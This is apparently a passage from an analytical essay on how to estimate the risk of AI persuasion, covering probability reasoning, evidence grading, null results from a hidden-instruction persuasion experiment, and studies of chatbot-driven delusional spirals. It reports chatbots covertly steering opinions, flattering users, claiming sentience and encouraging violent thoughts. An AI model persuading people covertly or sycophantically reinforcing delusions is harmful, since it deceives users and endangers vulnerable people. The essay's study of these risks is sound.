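The same evidence can therefore make a threat look remote or nearly certain, depending on whether the threat requires every premise or only one of them. Most threat models mix the two structures. Suppose an operator has to reach people, change their opinions by at least one of three techniques, and get them to act. If reaching people, each technique, and getting people to act all have independent 50% chances of success, the overall probability is 0.5 × 0.875 × 0.5, or about 22%. Showing that one technique doesn't work lowers it only to about 19%, while showing that the operator can't reach anyone lowers it to zero.

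Combining separate estimates makes it easy to get the answer one wants. A sceptic can divide a threat into ten steps, give each an 80% chance, and get an 11% chance that all of them happen. Someone who is worried can list ten routes to disaster, give each a 10% chance, and get a 65% chance that at least one happens. Both calculations assume independence. The sceptic should instead ask how likely each step is if all the earlier ones have succeeded, and the worried person should ask how likely each route is if the others have failed.

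Premises often share a source of error. For example, much of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from paid participants in online panels. Suppose there is a 50% chance that these participants respond like other people. If they do, each of four premises is 90% likely to be true, and if they don't, each is 10% likely. Each premise then has a 50% chance overall, but the four are much more likely to be all true, or all false, than if they were independent.

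| | All four needed | Any one enough |
|---|---|---|
| Independent premises | 6% | 94% |
| Premises that share a cause of error | 33% | 67% |
| Premises that are all true or all false together | 50% | 50% |

When findings share a source of error, they tend to be right or wrong together. An argument that needs all of them to be true is then more likely to hold than if their errors were independent, while an argument that needs only one is less likely to hold. Four possible routes to the same harm therefore add little confidence over one if the evidence for all four comes from the same panel.

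One premise can also make another less likely. People who are open to a chatbot's arguments are probably open to corrections too. A threat model that requires them to accept the chatbot's claims and then reject a fact-checker's can therefore be less likely than the 25% we would get by treating the two premises as independent. This problem is smaller if corrections fail because they reach few people.

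### Grading evidence before it guides policy

In 2020, while psychologists were offering advice on Covid-19, Hans IJzerman and colleagues argued that psychology was rarely ready to guide policy in a crisis. They proposed a standard way to decide when behavioural evidence is good enough for governments to use. Its nine "evidence readiness levels" are modelled on the scale NASA uses to judge whether a technology is ready for space. The levels begin with defining the problem together with the people it affects. Later levels require experiments that establish cause and effect, then large tests in settings close to the real one.

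SCORE began with a similar aim. According to The New York Times (2026), its founder, Adam Russell, wanted a kind of credit score for research, so that officials could see which findings were solid enough to "premise a policy on". *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) describes a faster approach in which people judged 100 claims from early pandemic research. Such predictions could help governments that have to act before anyone can run a replication.

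Automated replicability scores aren't accurate enough yet. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* sets a target of Brier scores consistently below 0.20.

A more basic objection is that no single score can capture how credible a finding is. SCORE also had at least five analysts independently reanalyse the data from each of 100 papers. About three-quarters of their analyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34% produced nearly the same effect size. The Center for Open Science reports that different measures of credibility were only weakly related, so a finding can do well on one and badly on another. A single score would not distinguish an effect that is probably due to chance from one that is reliable but occurs only in the laboratory.

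Waiting for better evidence also has a drawback. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues later checked 19 recommendations that behavioural scientists had made in April 2020 against 747 studies of the pandemic. They found evidence on 18, and two teams of reviewers agreed that it supported 16. Governments that had ignored all this advice until it reached a high readiness level would have missed some good ideas. But many of the recommendations were broad, and support for an idea doesn't show how much good it would do as a policy. The evidence on tailoring the language of messages was mixed.

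Grading scales are also designed for proposed policies, and they suit threats less well. By the time a study of one chatbot had passed through nine levels, people would be using a different model. Evidence on hidden persuasion in a heated election could never reach the highest levels, because researchers can't ethically test it. A government could therefore learn little about the size of the danger from its low grade.

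## Whether weak evidence should lower a risk estimate or widen it

A government can't infer the size of a danger from the grade of its evidence, but it still has to decide how worried to be. People disagree about how that judgement should change when a supporting study fails. Suppose an analyst expects a hidden instruction in a chatbot to shift a referendum by 2 to 4 points, then learns that the effects behind this forecast are only half as large as published. The analyst could halve the estimate to 1 to 2 points, or could conclude that they know less than before and widen it to 0 to 6.

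### The case for a lower estimate

Anyone who raises a risk estimate because a study finds a large effect should lower it if the study fails to replicate. Otherwise the estimate can only go up, which means it isn't really based on the studies.

Fears of this kind also have a poor record. Barnes writes in *Risks from AI persuasion* that people who worried about a decline in public knowledge have mostly been wrong, and asks for "a somewhat higher burden of evidence" before taking the next such worry seriously. Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that generative AI did not have the large effects people predicted in the 2024 elections, and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more.

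Alarm can also do harm. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* notes that a vice-president of the European Commission compared deepfakes of politicians to an atomic bomb, and warns that rules made in fear could limit free expression. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Felix Simon argues that democracy could suffer if people believe that politicians use AI to rig elections, even if this hardly ever happens. A false alarm about manipulation could therefore cause some of the distrust that people fear manipulation would cause.

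### The case for a wider range

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply that the available evidence is a biased sample. Researchers study what they can measure easily, and effects on a whole society are hard to measure in a laboratory. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. The three add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. This is a reason to check who is asking for more evidence, though a self-interested request can still be justified.

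*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it needs to be before we act. People who manage risks often have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. One objection is that this principle would forbid almost anything if someone described a terrible enough outcome. The paper's reply is that the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. That reply doesn't apply to a rigged referendum, which is a serious harm but much smaller than human extinction, so acting on it should require a higher probability.

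People who widen a range should widen it in both directions, because raising only the upper end raises the estimate. If we know little about how chatbots affect public opinion, they might do less harm than we thought, or even some good by talking people out of conspiracy theories.

### Two ways for evidence to fail

Bayesian reasoning adjusts a prior more when the evidence is stronger. Suppose an analyst's prior for the average effect of a new kind of chatbot is a bell curve centred on zero with a spread of 0.3 SD. A study then finds an effect of 0.4 SD, with a standard error of 0.1. The table shows what the analyst should believe at each stage, using the same arithmetic as shrinkage.

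| What the analyst has learned | Best estimate (SD) | 95% range | Chance that the effect exceeds 0.7 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | −0.59 to 0.59 | 1% |
| A study found 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.17 to 0.55 | 0.02% |
| The study's data were fake | 0 | −0.59 to 0.59 | 1% |
| A large, sound study found 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.02 to 0.06 | Practically none |

When the first study turns out to be worthless, the best estimate falls and the range widens. The chance of a very large effect rises from 0.02% to 1%, because the study had seemed to rule out very large effects as well as very small ones. When a large study then finds almost no effect, the range becomes very narrow.

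The right response depends on how the evidence failed. Large experiments looked for the backfire effect and didn't find it, so the estimate should be lower and narrower. Anyone who relied on the withdrawn draft from the Reddit experiment should return to what they believed before. There is no finding to discount on hidden persuasion in a heated election.

Much depends on the prior. With a spread of 0.1 SD instead of 0.3, an effect above 0.7 SD would be practically impossible before any evidence came in. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a new kind of campaign advertisement will choose a narrow prior, because decades of experiments have found that such advertisements have small effects, while someone who compares it to a spouse or a charismatic friend will choose a wide one. Arguments about whether to lower or widen an estimate are often about which comparison is right.

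### What a null result can rule out

When a study finds no effect, that is evidence against the effect if the study would probably have detected it. The eight-week experiment with a hidden instruction is a good example because it tested one question well but another poorly.

Velez and colleagues estimated the average change in opinion with a standard error of 0.018 SD. With their one-sided test, a study that precise has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 0.045 SD. It would almost always detect an effect of 0.2 SD, so we can be confident that this instruction did not have an average effect that large.

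When they measured support as a yes-or-no vote, their estimate was much less precise, with a standard error of 1.36 percentage points. If the instruction had shifted the vote by 2 points, the experiment would have had only a 43% chance of detecting it. A null result has a 57% chance of occurring if the effect is 2 points and a 95% chance if there is no effect, so someone who had thought the two equally likely should lower their probability of a 2-point effect from 50% to about 37%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point shift, the researchers would have needed about 29,000 people in the final survey instead of 2,566.

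The same experiment is therefore strong evidence against a shift large enough to produce a landslide, but weak evidence against a smaller one that could decide a close vote. A sceptic can fairly cite it against the large shift, and someone who wants a wider risk estimate can fairly point out that it is weak evidence against the small one.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Statistical uncertainty covers chance errors within a study but not mistakes in the reasoning built on it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the probability of harm if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

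P(harm) = P(harm if sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if flawed) × P(flawed)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. One in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess for the chance of a flaw, given an estimate they cite that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.

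A safety analysis for a particle collider in New York State put the risk of destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is far larger than the risk it calculated. Two other researchers found a flaw after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, so a flaw in a reassuring argument doesn't always mean that the danger is greater.

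This reasoning makes a large difference only to extreme estimates. Suppose any argument about AI persuasion has a 10% chance of being flawed, and that without a sound argument we would give an attempt to rig a referendum a 5% chance of success. A sceptic who calculated 0.1% should then say about 0.6%, six times as much. An alarmed analyst who calculated 90% should say about 82%. Someone who calculated 5% should keep that estimate. Ord and colleagues accept that doubt can lower an estimate as well as raise it, and say that it raises the estimate in their examples only because they chose arguments that claim a tiny risk. Few people claim that the risk from AI persuasion is one in a billion, so Ord and colleagues' paper gives less support for widening the estimate here than for physics experiments.

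The fallback figure of 5% is also a guess. Ord and colleagues call it the hardest part to estimate, and choosing it raises the same question as choosing the prior.

Separate arguments for the same conclusion reduce the problem. For the referendum, a sceptic can cite the eight-week experiment, the small share of conversations that concern politics and the poor results of ordinary campaigns. If each argument had an independent 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a thousand. But all three are based on existing persuaders, so a much better one could invalidate them all at once.

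### A small average can hide large effects

An average is also a poor guide to the people furthest from it. Suppose a chatbot shifts one user in 1,000 by 3 SD towards a dangerous belief and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect would be 0.003 SD, far too small for the eight-week experiment to detect. About 1,150 people in the hidden-instruction group completed its final survey, and a group that size would have roughly a one-in-three chance of including no one who is affected. If the chatbot had 100 million users, it would shift 100,000 of them by 3 SD.

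Whether this matters depends on the harm. Each vote counts once, however strongly the voter feels, so those 100,000 people could change at most 100,000 votes, or 0.1% of the users' total. A small average effect is therefore reassuring about elections, unless the result is very close, but not about suicide, violence or psychosis, where the few people most affected suffer nearly all the harm.

### Users drawn into delusions

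Reports of such people have accumulated since 2025. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites almost 300 cases, collected by a support organization called the Human Line Project, in which long conversations with a chatbot left people highly confident in outlandish beliefs. Journalists have linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence, analysing 391,562 messages from 19 people's chat logs. One person believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Another discussed supposed discoveries in physics and tried to found a church. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as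 sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

These figures describe conversations that had already gone badly. Many participants came from a support group, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how often equally sycophantic conversations do no harm.

Other researchers have looked for cases in much larger populations.

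| Source | Who or what they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bergson and colleagues | Mental health patients at one American medical centre whose psychosis got worse with chatbot use | 0.013% (28 of 215,712) |
| Aarhus University | Danish psychiatric patients for whom chatbot use seemed harmful in any way | 0.07% (38 of nearly 54,000) |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week | 0.07% |
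| *Who's in Charge?* | Conversations in which a chatbot appeared to have distorted the user's view of reality | 0.048% |

All four rates are tiny, but chatbots have so many users that they can still mean many people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses the example of a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At a rate of 0.048%, about 48,000 of them would involve such a distortion. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives a rate that would mean about 490,000 people a week among 700 million users.

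But the OpenAI figure counts users who show signs of psychosis, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Some would show those signs even if chatbots had no effect on them, because people with psychosis use chatbots too. OpenAI also warns that its detection system produces false positives. If only 0.01% of users had such symptoms and the system wrongly flagged 0.06% of the others, it would report the same 0.07%, and six out of seven flagged users would not have the symptoms.

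The hospital figures have the opposite weakness, because they include only cases that a doctor or nurse happened to write down. In Aarhus University's *New research*, lead researcher Søren Dinesen Østergaard says he thinks his team found only "the tip of the iceberg".

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) judged that chatbot use had worsened existing or emerging symptoms in 18 of their 28 cases, and had brought on symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Seventeen of the 28 people were having their first psychotic episode, which suggests that people in the early stages of the illness may be especially vulnerable. It could also mean that people who are becoming ill start using chatbots more.

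The review *Characterizing the spiral* states that no reported case has yet established that a chatbot caused a delusion, and that many reports include no psychiatric assessment. Individual cases usually have other possible causes. For example, Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot seemed to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but drugs had brought on his mania.

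The evidence therefore shows that chatbots sometimes encourage delusions, but not how many people are worse off as a result. The case for a wide range is much stronger here than for elections, because the number could be a few hundred people or many thousands, and experiments on average persuasion can't narrow it down.

This evidence gives much less support to the fear that someone could implant a chosen belief. In the logs, chatbots mostly agreed with and elaborated on ideas that users raised. Barnes notes that brain damage and drugs can make people firmly believe absurd things, but that inducing one particular belief seems much harder.

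### Would human limits stop a better persuader?

In survey experiments, larger models were more persuasive than smaller ones that had the same further training, so a null result with today's models may not hold for later ones. Results that depend on people rather than on the model should last longest.

Attention looks like such a limit, because a more persuasive model doesn't make people want to discuss basic income. But the hidden campaign still reached 51% of users. If a future model could shift those users as much in passing as today's models do in an open conversation (21 points), support among all users would shift by about 11 points, compared with the 1 point observed. The experiment is therefore reassuring mostly because the argument moved the people it reached so little, and that could change with the model. Velez and colleagues used only DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and trained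 neither to persuade.

A better model might still fail if people need more facts than two sentences can hold before they are persuaded. It would have to say more, and people would notice. Velez and colleagues tested this by using software that predicts users' preferences to compare hidden and open persuasion in replies to the same messages. The hidden versions scored 0.41 SD higher, which suggests that open persuasion makes a chatbot less pleasant to use.

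The openly persuasive chatbot changed minds even though it seemed biased, so distrust protects people mainly if they stop using the chatbot. Someone who relies on an assistant for work may tolerate a lot of bias. Barnes adds that a persuader doesn't need to change anyone's mind permanently if people keep coming back before the effect wears off.

Strong prior beliefs protect people from selective persuasion less than they seem to. Suppose a careful reasoner gives a claim odds of 1 to 1,000, and a chatbot presents ten true facts, each twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the reasoner takes them for a fair sample, the odds rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, and the claim now looks as likely as not. The reasoner goes wrong by not knowing that the chatbot left out the facts on the other side. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*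 uses a mathematical model to argue that even a perfectly rational user can spiral into delusion with a chatbot that is biased towards agreement. Good reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee protection against any persuader, especially one that controls which facts a person sees. Access to other sources of information protects people better, and most people still have it.

Some of the worst findings about delusions may also be specific to particular models. Of the 28 cases that Bergson and colleagues found, 24 were recorded after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. Only a little over half of the study period came after that date, though growth in chatbot use and in doctors' awareness of the problem may also have contributed. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 92% of its difficult mental health tests, compared with 27% for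 the previous version. But *DelusionEval* (2026) gave newer chatbots 677 conversation histories based on the transcripts of 18 people who had reported delusional spirals, and found that the chatbots still showed behaviours typical of such spirals.

### What would change each side's mind

People who favour a low estimate should raise it if a model trained to persuade had a large effect on ordinary users in a field experiment, or if the effect kept growing over many months. The most convincing evidence about delusions would come from AI companies. When a company replaces a sycophantic model, it could give the new one to randomly chosen users first and compare how many in each group later show signs of psychosis. If the rate was lower in the group with the new model, that would be strong evidence that the old one had been doing harm.

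People who favour a wide range should narrow it if several generations of more capable models all had the same small effect in ordinary use. They should say in advance how many generations would be enough, because otherwise they can answer every null result by pointing to the next model.

National health records could also change either side's view, but only about large effects. Suppose a country records 2,000 first psychotic episodes a year. Chance alone typically changes that number by about 45, so if cases rose by 200 as chatbot use spread, the increase would be noticeable, but a rise of 20 would not.

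The two sides already agree on more policies than their risk estimates suggest. Casper and colleagues mainly want rules that help governments identify and study AI risks. The article they criticize, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, asks for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policies. Requiring companies to run and publish comparisons like the one above would commit a government to very little, and would be more useful to people unsure of the danger than to people convinced either way.
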